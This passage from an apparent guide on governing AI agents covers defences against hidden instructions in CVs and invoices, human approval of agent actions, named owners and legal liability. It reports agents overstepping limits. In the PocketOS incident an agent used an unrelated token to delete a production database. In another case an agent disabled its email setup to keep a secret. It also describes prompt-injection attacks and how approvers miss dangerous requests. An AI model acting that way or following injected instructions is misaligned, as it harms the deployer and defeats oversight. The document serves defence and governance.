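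A flag shouldn't lead to automatic rejection, because watermarks and decorative text caused some false alarms, and a document's author may not know it contains hidden text. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes a report by the company RWA.io that contained hidden text meant to steer AI summaries. The company was as surprised as he was.

### Extracting facts before judging them

Visible persuasion needs a different control. As with the invoices, a model can first copy the relevant facts into fixed fields, and the judgement can then rely on those fields alone. The model cannot copy praise into fields that accept only dates, numbers and choices from a short list, though it could copy praise into a free-text field for "strengths". Often ordinary software can apply the rule to the fields, so no model has to make the overall judgement.

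Having the model fill in a form discards anything that doesn't fit, such as an unusual career that would suit the job. The model may also fill in the form wrongly. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from CVs and asked models to mark each one as present, absent or unclear, detection rates ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Asking only for a yes or no can hide missing qualifications completely. For a backend engineering job, the score MiniMax-M3 gave the candidate fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the removals, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time.

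Each document, like each invoice, should also have its own session. When Roy and colleagues showed models two CVs together, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger CV less than half the time if it came first. Separate sessions remove this order effect.

### Checking passages and outside records

The model should give an exact quotation for each finding, and software should confirm that the words appear in the visible text. A recruiter can then check an important finding in seconds. In tests by Roy and colleagues, attacks reversed 93 decisions, and the stated reasons for all 93 contained a new fault. Checking the reasons against the CV could therefore have exposed these attacks. But a real quotation may not support the finding, and there is no passage to quote for an omission. Matthew Sutton of Advai, who presented the tender scenario, considers it unrealistic for people to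 check the context of every answer, so they should concentrate on the passages that decide the outcome.

A quotation proves only that the document makes a claim. To find out whether the claim is true, the organisation needs a source the applicant doesn't control, such as a university's confirmation of a degree or its own records of a supplier's past deliveries. Sometimes giving one source priority is enough. In the town aid tests, an attacker could put a qualifying income in an attachment while the official form showed a higher one. Software that copies the income from the form would ignore the attachment. Outside checks take time, so employers can save the slow ones for finalists. Many claims, such as having led a difficult project, have no independent record.

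### Reading a random sample of originals

People should read some of the originals in full, including documents the system rejected, before they see the model's result, which could otherwise influence them. Reading originals is the best way to find omissions, but it is unreliable for catching attempts to manipulate the model. If 1% of documents contain hidden text, a random sample of 100 has only a 63% chance of including any of them.

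The sample mainly measures how often the model and a careful reader disagree, but people also disagree with each other. When Roy and colleagues asked experts to compare CVs, the experts' judgements matched the intended order 79.6% of the time. Having two people read some of the same documents mostly takes staff time, and it shows how much disagreement is normal.

### Recording how people used the output

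For each case, the organisation should keep the original file, the visible text, the extracted fields, the quotations and the model version. It should also record who saw the output and whether they followed it. Without this record, the decision owner can't tell which past decisions were affected by a newly discovered manipulation. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) warns that US agencies may struggle to defend a contract award if evaluators can't explain how they reached their conclusions or whether they checked the AI's findings.

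Roy and colleagues add that the record should distinguish qualifications the candidate has from those a manager waived, because both can lead to the same shortlist. Managers should enter waivers through ordinary software. Under the screening rule alone, the models followed 65% of requests from unauthorised staff to drop a requirement. A record prevents nothing by itself, and it contains personal data that the organisation has to protect.

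### Screening 4,000 CVs

Suppose a company receives 4,000 applications for backend engineering jobs and has 40 interview places. The job requires three years of experience, SQL, REST APIs (a common way for programs to exchange data) and automated testing. At the rate Zhang and colleagues found, about 40 CVs will contain hidden text, and at most four or so of those will contain an instruction. The company could screen them like this:

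1. Software reads each CV from its page images and compares the result with the text in the file. The cheap detector costs about 40 cents for the whole batch. A recruiter looks at the flagged CVs, which continue through the process on their visible text.
2. A model with no tools reads one CV per session. It marks each requirement as present, absent or unclear, and quotes a passage for every "present".
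3. Software confirms the quotations and applies the rule. Say 300 candidates meet all four requirements, 200 are unclear and 3,500 fail.
4. Recruiters read the first two groups in full and choose the 40. The model doesn't rank anyone.
5. Recruiters also read 150 random CVs from the 3,500 that failed, without knowing the result.
6. The company checks employment history and references before it makes an offer, and it records each step.

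At five minutes per CV, the recruiters read 650 CVs in about 54 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 4,000. Skills and instructions hidden in a CV don't reach the model, and there is no field for visible boasting. A candidate who openly lies about knowing SQL will go undetected until the interview or the reference check, just as with a human screener.

The bigger risk is that the model misreads honest candidates' CVs. Even if none of the 150 rejected CVs was rejected by mistake, the true error rate could still be 2%, which would mean 70 suitable people rejected. Before using the system, the company should remove known qualifications from some test CVs, describe other qualifications in unusual words, and see how often the model marks them correctly. If it does as badly as MiniMax-M3 did with missing requirements, the company needs to use a different model or have people read more of the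 CVs.

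## Choosing which actions need human approval

The invoice and CV systems both send some cases to a person. Staff have limited time and attention, so a company has to decide in advance which actions will wait for someone's approval.

The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise against delegating this decision to the agent. If the agent chose when to ask for approval, an instruction hidden in a document could lead it to treat a fraudulent payment as routine.

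### Sorting the actions

A company could apply the agencies' three criteria, impact, likelihood and reversibility, like this:

1. List every action the tools allow. Split an action in two if its risk depends on the values. Paying a registered account and paying a new one use the same tool, but the second is much riskier.
2. Write down the worst realistic loss from one mistaken action, and from the same mistake repeated until someone notices.
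3. Estimate how often the action will be wrong, using test results where they exist. Assume more errors when the values come from an outsider's document than when they come from the company's records.
4. Find out who can undo the action and how long they have. If nobody has ever tried the recovery procedure, treat the action as irreversible.
5. Let low-impact or easily reversed actions run. Hold actions that could do serious, lasting harm if they are sometimes legitimate, and refuse them if they never are. For anything in between, the likelihood of error decides.

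For the invoice assistant, the result might look like this, with guesses for the likelihoods until the company has test results:

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Low | Medium | Yes, before payment | Run, and check a sample |
| Pay up to $5,000 to a registered account | Medium | Low | Often, because it knows the supplier | Run within the daily limit |
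| Pay a larger sum | High | Low | Sometimes | Hold for approval |
| Pay a new payee or a changed account | High | High | Rarely | Hold for approval |
| Edit the supplier register | High | High | Yes, but money may already have gone | Refuse |
| Delete emails or logs | High | Low | No | Refuse |

The agencies would hold a request to delete logs until a person reviews it. The invoice assistant never needs to delete logs, so refusing the request is simpler. The control layer then enforces the table.

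### How much work approval takes

If an approver needs two minutes for each of 10,000 monthly payments, approving them all would take about 333 hours a month, the work of two full-time employees. If only 400 of them have a new payee, changed bank details or a large sum, approving just those would take about 13 hours.

Two minutes is too short to check changed bank details, because someone has to phone the supplier. If 100 of the 400 payments need a 15-minute call, the total rises to 35 hours. Reviewing another 200 invoices that fail one of the control layer's other checks would bring it to about 42 hours, still far less than 333 hours.

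Selective approval also makes bad requests a larger share of what the approver sees. With ten hostile invoices a month, someone who approves every payment sees one in every 1,000. If all ten ask for payment to a new account, they are all among the 400 that need approval, and the approver sees one in every 40. But a hostile invoice that keeps the registered account and asks for a small sum won't reach the approver, so the company still needs its other checks.

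### Do approvers catch bad requests?

The largest published figures come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command, though they may just want a different plan.

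Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, and Anthropic was promoting auto mode. An accountant who is responsible for the money would probably catch more than 13.6%, but may get tired in the same way.

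The automated check makes mistakes too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. Another group, which first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, blocked only about 40%. This group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules, then approved 67%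 of the unrequested actions it was asked about. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since some people may have wanted the insurance. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and a company that puts most of its actions in the "hold" row has the same problem.

Expert reviewers are better at catching an AI system's errors, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real systems may be wrong less often, but rarer errors are not necessarily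 easier to catch.

People are even worse at noticing that someone has manipulated their agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with a compromised agent. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's advice on whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it.

AI advice can also make reviewers more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt collection cases against a list of legal requirements. An AI assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the original filings. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without. The students had more time than court attorneys, who spend an average of four minutes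 on a case.

The highlighted passages may explain much of the difference between this result and the others. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which a company can partly control.

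### What the approver needs to see

A request can look harmless on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient, and nothing in the request looks wrong.

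Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
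| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It is uncertain whether rearranging those facts helped, because the study was small and its margin of error includes the possibility of no effect. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The statement of the consequence on the last screen came from software that recorded what the agent did and which files it used to make other files, not from the agent itself. This matters because a hijacked invoice assistant could write that the supplier had confirmed the new account by phone. Anthropic similarly keeps the agent's explanations from its automated check so that they can't influence its result. Hossain and colleagues warn that people may also trust a wrong summary from the recording software, so every statement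 should link to its evidence.

For a held payment, the approver should see:

- the original invoice, as an image of the visible page;
- the exact payee, account, amount and order in the pending payment;
- the company's own records of that supplier, including the registered account and the goods received;
- the reason the software held the payment, such as "this account differs from the registered one".

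If the company wants to include the model's summary, the approver should see it only after recording a first decision. Changed bank details still need the phone call even if they match the original invoice, because a criminal's invoice will openly show the criminal's account.

The software also shouldn't treat repeated approvals as permission for future actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. They recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.

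A company can test its approvers by adding a few fake payment requests to the queue each month and counting how many they stop. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a low rejection rate means the requests are good or nobody is reading them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database in 2026. The AI Incident Database dates the loss to 24 April, while IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* puts it in May. The IT Brew article reports that the AI agent involved had "blanket permission" to run deletion commands without confirmation. The founder's account shows where that permission came from.

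According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't work. The agent looked for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held PocketOS's live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its written instructions prohibited destructive commands. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

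The backups PocketOS could reach were deleted with the database, and its newest other copy was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, both companies confirmed to 6abc (*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

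The two companies disagree about whether customers could restrict what Railway's tokens allowed. Crane wrote that they couldn't. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there.

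Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself. That might have saved the database, but the command identified the volume only by a long code, so a busy approver could easily have assumed that it belonged to the test environment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found similarly uninformative approval requests in 31. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. A token that worked only for web domains would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS even if nobody was paying attention, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse.

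### Can a person stay involved at every step?

MeriTalk (2026) reported that US officials disagreed about how much human involvement AI systems need at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

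Rojas is right about the workload, and the experiments suggest that people who had to approve every action would do it badly. Users of coding agents seem to reach the same conclusion. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. However, reporting an action afterwards is too late if nobody can undo it, and nobody could have interrupted the PocketOS agent in nine seconds.

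Phogat's principle is easier to defend if people can be "in the loop" without approving every step. At the invoice company, people would set the limits, decide whether to approve the 400 unusual payments and be able to stop the assistant. Both officials could probably accept that. They would be more likely to disagree about an agency without enough staff to review even those 400 payments. Phogat's principle implies that such an agency shouldn't use the system, while Rojas might accept it with tighter privileges.

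### When a fixed limit protects better

A fixed limit is better than human approval when software can check the condition against reliable records, when the action is never legitimate, or when requests arrive faster than people can examine them.

Suppose ten requests a month to pay a criminal's account reach an approver. If the approver does as well as the volunteers with the best screen, two or three will go through. The rule that payments may go only to registered accounts stops all ten, as long as the register is correct. It should also bind the approver, so that nobody can release a payment to a changed account before an authorised employee has updated the register. A person still decides whether an account can be paid, but less often and with better evidence.

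Hossain and colleagues also tested their recording software as a way to allow or block actions automatically, without human approval. For one agent, the share of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. When the records were incomplete and the software blocked all uncertain actions, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending uncertain actions to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

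A delay can protect the company where a strict limit would block too much. Few invoices are due the same day, so waiting a day before the first payment to any new account causes few problems and gives staff time to notice a mistake.

Human approvers are most useful when the facts needed for a decision aren't in the company's records. If a pipe bursts and the office manager hires a plumber who isn't in the supplier register, a fixed rule can only refuse the invoice, but an approver can ask the office manager whether the plumber came.

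## Naming an owner for each output and action

The invoice company sends more than 9,000 payments a month without anyone approving them. Each one depends on a model, several tools and a set of records that different people look after. The company needs to decide in advance who answers for a payment that goes to the wrong account.

### How ownership disappears

Suppose the assistant at first only suggests which order an invoice belongs to, and a clerk checks each suggestion. The suggestions are nearly always right, so after a few months the clerk accepts them without opening the invoice. Later, a developer removes the clerk's step because it never changes anything. The assistant's output now determines which invoices the company pays, although no manager chose that. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language model applications, describes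 the first step in this process, in which people who see a confident output may defer to it instead of making the decision themselves.

Ownership also becomes unclear when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical case in which planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly handle a task such as approving payments and get it wrong. Perhaps the planning agent chose to pay an invoice that day, the retrieval agent took an account number from an old email, and the execution agent sent the money. Because the logs are fragmented and each agent handled only its own part, the company can't tell which component or design choice caused the error, so it struggles to explain the payment or hold anyone responsible. Rerunning the task may not reveal the cause, because agents can act differently on identical prompts.

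The parts of a system often belong to different teams and suppliers. An outside provider trains the model, the IT department runs the payment software, and purchasing keeps the supplier register. Any of them can change their part without telling the accounts department, so the system running in June may differ from the one tested in March.

Several parties can share the blame for what an agent does. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make working agents misbehave. In one case, someone other than the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email setup without the owner's knowledge. Shapira and colleagues leave open who was at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set access controls, the developers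 whose software gave the agent unrestricted access to its computer, or the model's provider.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thinks the usual solutions, assigning responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, distort what responsibility means. He prefers to ask what each person caused, and whether that person acted knowingly and freely.

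*Designing Responsibility* (2017) considers the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If this excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and nobody is responsible. It also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Nobody in particular may have caused "the loss of $4,000", but the more precise description "no software compared the account number with the register" points to whoever should have required that check.

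Tracing a failure to individual mistakes has limits. The people who knew about a flaw may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. Even when an inquiry finds every individual mistake, the mistakes may look small beside the damage. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint particular people in advance to watch for flaws in how the organisation works and correct them or recommend corrections. If those people neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame next time. He admits the irony that his solution involves even more people, though their duties are more precise.

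### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also assign responsibility to the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how some human operators take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, but they protect the system's reputation rather than the driver.

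One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline blamed it primarily on human error. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that this account left out the designers, managers and regulators who had created the conditions for those mistakes.

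She finds a similar mismatch in aviation, where US rules make the pilot directly responsible for an aircraft that software controls for most of the flight. A clerk who approves payments could be in the same position, named as the approver even though someone else designed the screen and set the workload.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of investigation had identified what was at fault. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a publicised accident. The invoice company should therefore be slow to name a culprit in the first days after a loss, when the clerk's approval may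 be the only evidence anyone has looked at.

### Appointing the owners

A company can assign ownership in five steps:

1. Name one system owner for the assistant. This should be a person, because a committee can't answer the phone.
2. List every decision that the assistant's output shapes, and name a decision owner for each. This person answers for the result, whatever caused it.
3. Name an owner for each tool and data source. Tool owners answer for who may use the tool and within what limits, and data owners for whether the records are correct. Both must warn the system owner before they change anything.
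4. Have a senior person accept the residual risk in writing. The document should state the largest loss that person is accepting and the date on which the acceptance expires.
5. Put all the names in one list, with a deputy for each.

In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a similar division of responsibility for small and medium-sized companies. They make the business owner accountable for the process, IT for the connections between systems, security for permissions, and management for any decision to expand. Their example is also an agent that checks invoices, and the finance staff remain accountable for booking and payment.

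In the agencies' scenario, naming a decision owner lets someone take charge of a wrong payment before anyone knows which agent went wrong. The head of accounts answers for the payment as soon as someone discovers the error, and must try to recover the money, explain the loss to the finance director, and ask the other owners to investigate their parts. Finding the cause still depends on good records.

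The senior person who accepts the risk should not be the system owner. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, and he warns that the two can conflict. The system owner knows the assistant best but probably wants the project to succeed. The finance director is more independent but knows less about the assistant, so should consult someone outside the project, such as a security specialist, before signing.

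### Testing each appointment

An appointment is worth little unless the person has the information, time, authority and means to stop the system. Koch and Wellbrock say that reviewers without time, criteria, evidence, training and the authority to reject an output are "formally responsible but practically powerless". Asking people whether they have what they need isn't a good test, since few will admit to their manager that they don't. It is better to have them show it:

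- For information, pick a payment at random from last month and have the owner explain why it went out, using only records that the owner can open.
- For time, compare the work with the hours available. Checking held payments and failed invoices takes about 42 hours a month in the earlier estimate. If the head of accounts has only 20 staff hours for it, the appointment fails.
- For authority, look for a case in which the owner refused something that a colleague wanted, and the refusal held. A new owner has no such cases, so the finance director should write down what the owner may refuse without asking anyone.
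- For the means to stop the system, run a drill. The owner should be able to stop the payments without help, and someone should time it.

The test differs a little between owners. The finance director must be able to order a shutdown at any hour and have someone on duty who will carry it out, but doesn't need to know how to do it personally. The owner of the supplier register needs a way to freeze changes to it, but doesn't need to control the model. If an owner fails the test, the company can supply what is missing, appoint someone who already has it, or reduce what the assistant is allowed to do.

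### The owners of the invoice assistant

For the invoice assistant, the list might look like this:

| Role | Person | Answers for | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Head of finance systems | The rules, tests and choice of model | The whole assistant |
| Decision owner | Head of accounts | Every payment, and every match that accounts relies on | All outgoing payments |
| Payment tool | Treasury manager | Who may use the tool, and up to what amount | The assistant's access to the tool |
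| Mailbox | IT manager | Which emails the assistant can read | The assistant's access to email |
| Supplier register and orders | Head of purchasing | Correct account numbers and open orders | Changes to either record |
| Record of goods received | Warehouse manager | Correct delivery records | Payment for a disputed delivery |
| Residual risk | Finance director | Accepting a loss of up to $100,000 | Anything above, by ordering it |

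Suppose the assistant pays $4,000 to a criminal because someone entered a false account number in the register. The head of accounts deals with the loss. The head of purchasing has to explain how the number got into the register, and the head of finance systems has to explain why no check caught it. If both acted reasonably, the loss may be part of the risk the finance director accepted.

### Where the company's authority ends

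Nobody on this list can answer for how the provider trained the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues consider this the place where accountability most often breaks down. Their layered accountability framework divides an application into four layers and assigns each to someone:

| Layer | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The model and where it came from | The provider, and anyone who trained the model further |
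| The application built around it | The application's developer and the organisation using it |
| Human review | The organisation and the professional who reviews the output |
| Governance, audit and redress | The organisation |

The framework also requires "role clarity", meaning that every override, configuration change and sign-off can be traced to a named individual. An organisation can enforce this internally, but it has no authority over the provider. It can choose another model, negotiate the contract, or rely on whatever duties the law places on providers. The invoice company's system owner should therefore ask for a contract clause requiring notice of model changes, and keep the assistant easy to move to a different model.

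The framework suits the CV screening system better than the invoice assistant, because it assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for agents, which may complete an action before anyone can review it. They suggest authorising actions in advance, capping them and making them reversible, much as a control layer does. They also say that nobody has yet validated the framework in a real deployment. Since the governance layer belongs to the organisation as a whole, a company that copied the table but ignored role clarity would still have no specific person to contact.

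### When an owner leaves or the use changes

A list of owners soon goes out of date. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives. Employees at some of these companies had used simple building tools to create thousands of agents, and oversight hadn't kept up. The interviewees feared agents that kept giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. Almost all of the interviewees wanted to begin with an inventory listing each agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is still active.

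Ten interviews is a small sample, and Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The reported survey results cover what executives want. For example, 80.2% rated automatic blocking of agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. These results show that practitioners worry about missing owners, but they don't show how many agents lack one.

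According to the interviewees, agents usually run with the access of the person who created them. One interviewee, who works in healthcare, explained that someone without access to patient records could get it by using a colleague's agent. When the creator leaves, IT can close the account, which may stop the invoice assistant from working, or keep it open so that suppliers get paid, which leaves the assistant with a former employee's access. Koch and Wellbrock recommend giving each agent its own identity, with permissions that the company can revoke. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

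With a separate identity in place, the company can treat a departure as routine. The deputy takes over on the day the owner leaves, and a permanent successor has to pass the four tests within, say, 30 days. Until then, nobody may add tools or raise limits. If nobody takes over, the assistant loses its payment tool and only prepares payments for people to release. Software can enforce this. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent not listed. The company could also treat an agent without a current owner as unlisted.

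A change of use is harder to notice than a resignation. Suppose the purchasing department starts ranking suppliers by how often the assistant flags their invoices. The head of accounts agreed to answer for payments, not for which suppliers lose business. The ranking needs its own decision owner, probably the head of purchasing, who should check whether the flags mean what the department assumes, since a supplier may get many flags only because its invoices have an unusual layout. The company is more likely to learn of such uses if anyone exporting the assistant's results must name a person and a purpose. A higher spending limit, or any change that calls for a retest, should also prompt a review of the list. The finance director should have to renew the acceptance of risk every year.

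### Is a named owner only a scapegoat?

A company could use a list of owners like this one to choose in advance whom to blame when the system fails. Even a well-meaning company can create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for failures they had little control over. Naming an owner who fails the four tests may be worse than naming no one, since everyone else can stop worrying about the system.

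The best protection is to make someone responsible for fixing an owner's lack of power. Anyone on the list should be able to refuse the role, or give it up, without penalty. The finance director must then supply what is missing, restrict the assistant, or keep it running and answer for it personally. If the head of accounts asks in writing for 42 hours a month and gets 20, the person who refused the other 22 should answer for a fraud that a rushed clerk missed. Investigators should also examine whoever designed the approval screen, set the workload or ignored earlier warnings, not only the last person who handled the payment.

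Not naming the individuals responsible also has drawbacks. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately not assigning individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson finds this understandable but argues that an analysis that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision makers.

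The case for naming owners rests mostly on reasoning and on accidents in other industries, because neither Koch and Wellbrock nor Chaturvedi and colleagues tested whether companies with named owners lose less money. Thompson also accepts that the faults of individuals may not account for all of the harm, and he would still let courts and regulators penalise the organisation. A supplier or customer who loses money may have a claim against the company itself, whoever it has named as owner.

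## Who is legally responsible when the system causes harm

A company's list of owners sets out who must act inside the company, but it doesn't bind a court. Nobody can sue an AI system, so any loss it causes falls on the deployer (the organisation that uses it), the provider that supplied it, the attacker, an employee or the victim. The rules vary by country, and few mention hidden instructions, so courts will mostly have to apply older law to these cases.

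### A chatbot that misquoted a fare

In the best-known ruling against a deployer, Air Canada lost a dispute over a small sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

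In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), an airline's chatbot had given a customer inaccurate information. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that the customer had no reason to trust one page over another.

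The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a chatbot that no outsider had tampered with. If hidden text in a document had caused the wrong answer, the airline could have argued that it took reasonable care and an attacker got past its safeguards. The success of that defense would depend on what precautions the airline had taken.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or point to someone else's fault. A deployer could blame the criminal who wrote the document, for example, but would have trouble calling the attack unforeseeable when security agencies have published warnings about such attacks. The claimant must still prove the other elements of the claim, such as negligence.

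### Software that rejects job applicants

A supplier can also be liable for decisions its customers make with its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform, and every employer turned him down. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination, and Workday argued that employers make the decisions.

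In July 2024 a federal court in California let part of Mobley v. Workday go ahead. According to Mobley's complaint, employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday's software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. If that is true, Workday may count as the employers' agent under discrimination law. In May 2025 the court allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The court did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

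This theory adds a defendant without releasing the employer. It would also be hard to apply to hidden text. An applicant who loses an interview to someone with a manipulated CV has been treated unfairly, but US discrimination law helps only if the unfairness is connected with a protected characteristic such as age or race. One manipulated CV would rarely show that connection, but a system that regularly rewards hidden keywords might, if older applicants hide keywords less often.

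### Contracts that software makes

American law has recognised electronic agents since long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, the program's action must also be legally attributable to the party it would bind. Canadian provinces have similar statutes.

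Suppose a purchasing assistant accepts an offer of 500 chairs. The company can't escape the contract just because no employee read the offer. If the seller hid an instruction in the offer, the ordinary rules on fraud should let the company cancel. The case is harder if a criminal planted an instruction in some other document that makes the assistant order from an honest seller. The seller relied on an order from the company's own system, but the company never wanted the chairs. The 1999 Act largely leaves such errors to the general law of mistake.

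### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on organisations that use high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online text of the main provision, requires them to:

- follow the provider's instructions, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that it presents a risk;
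- report a serious incident immediately;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months;
- inform affected workers, and people about whom the system helps to make decisions.

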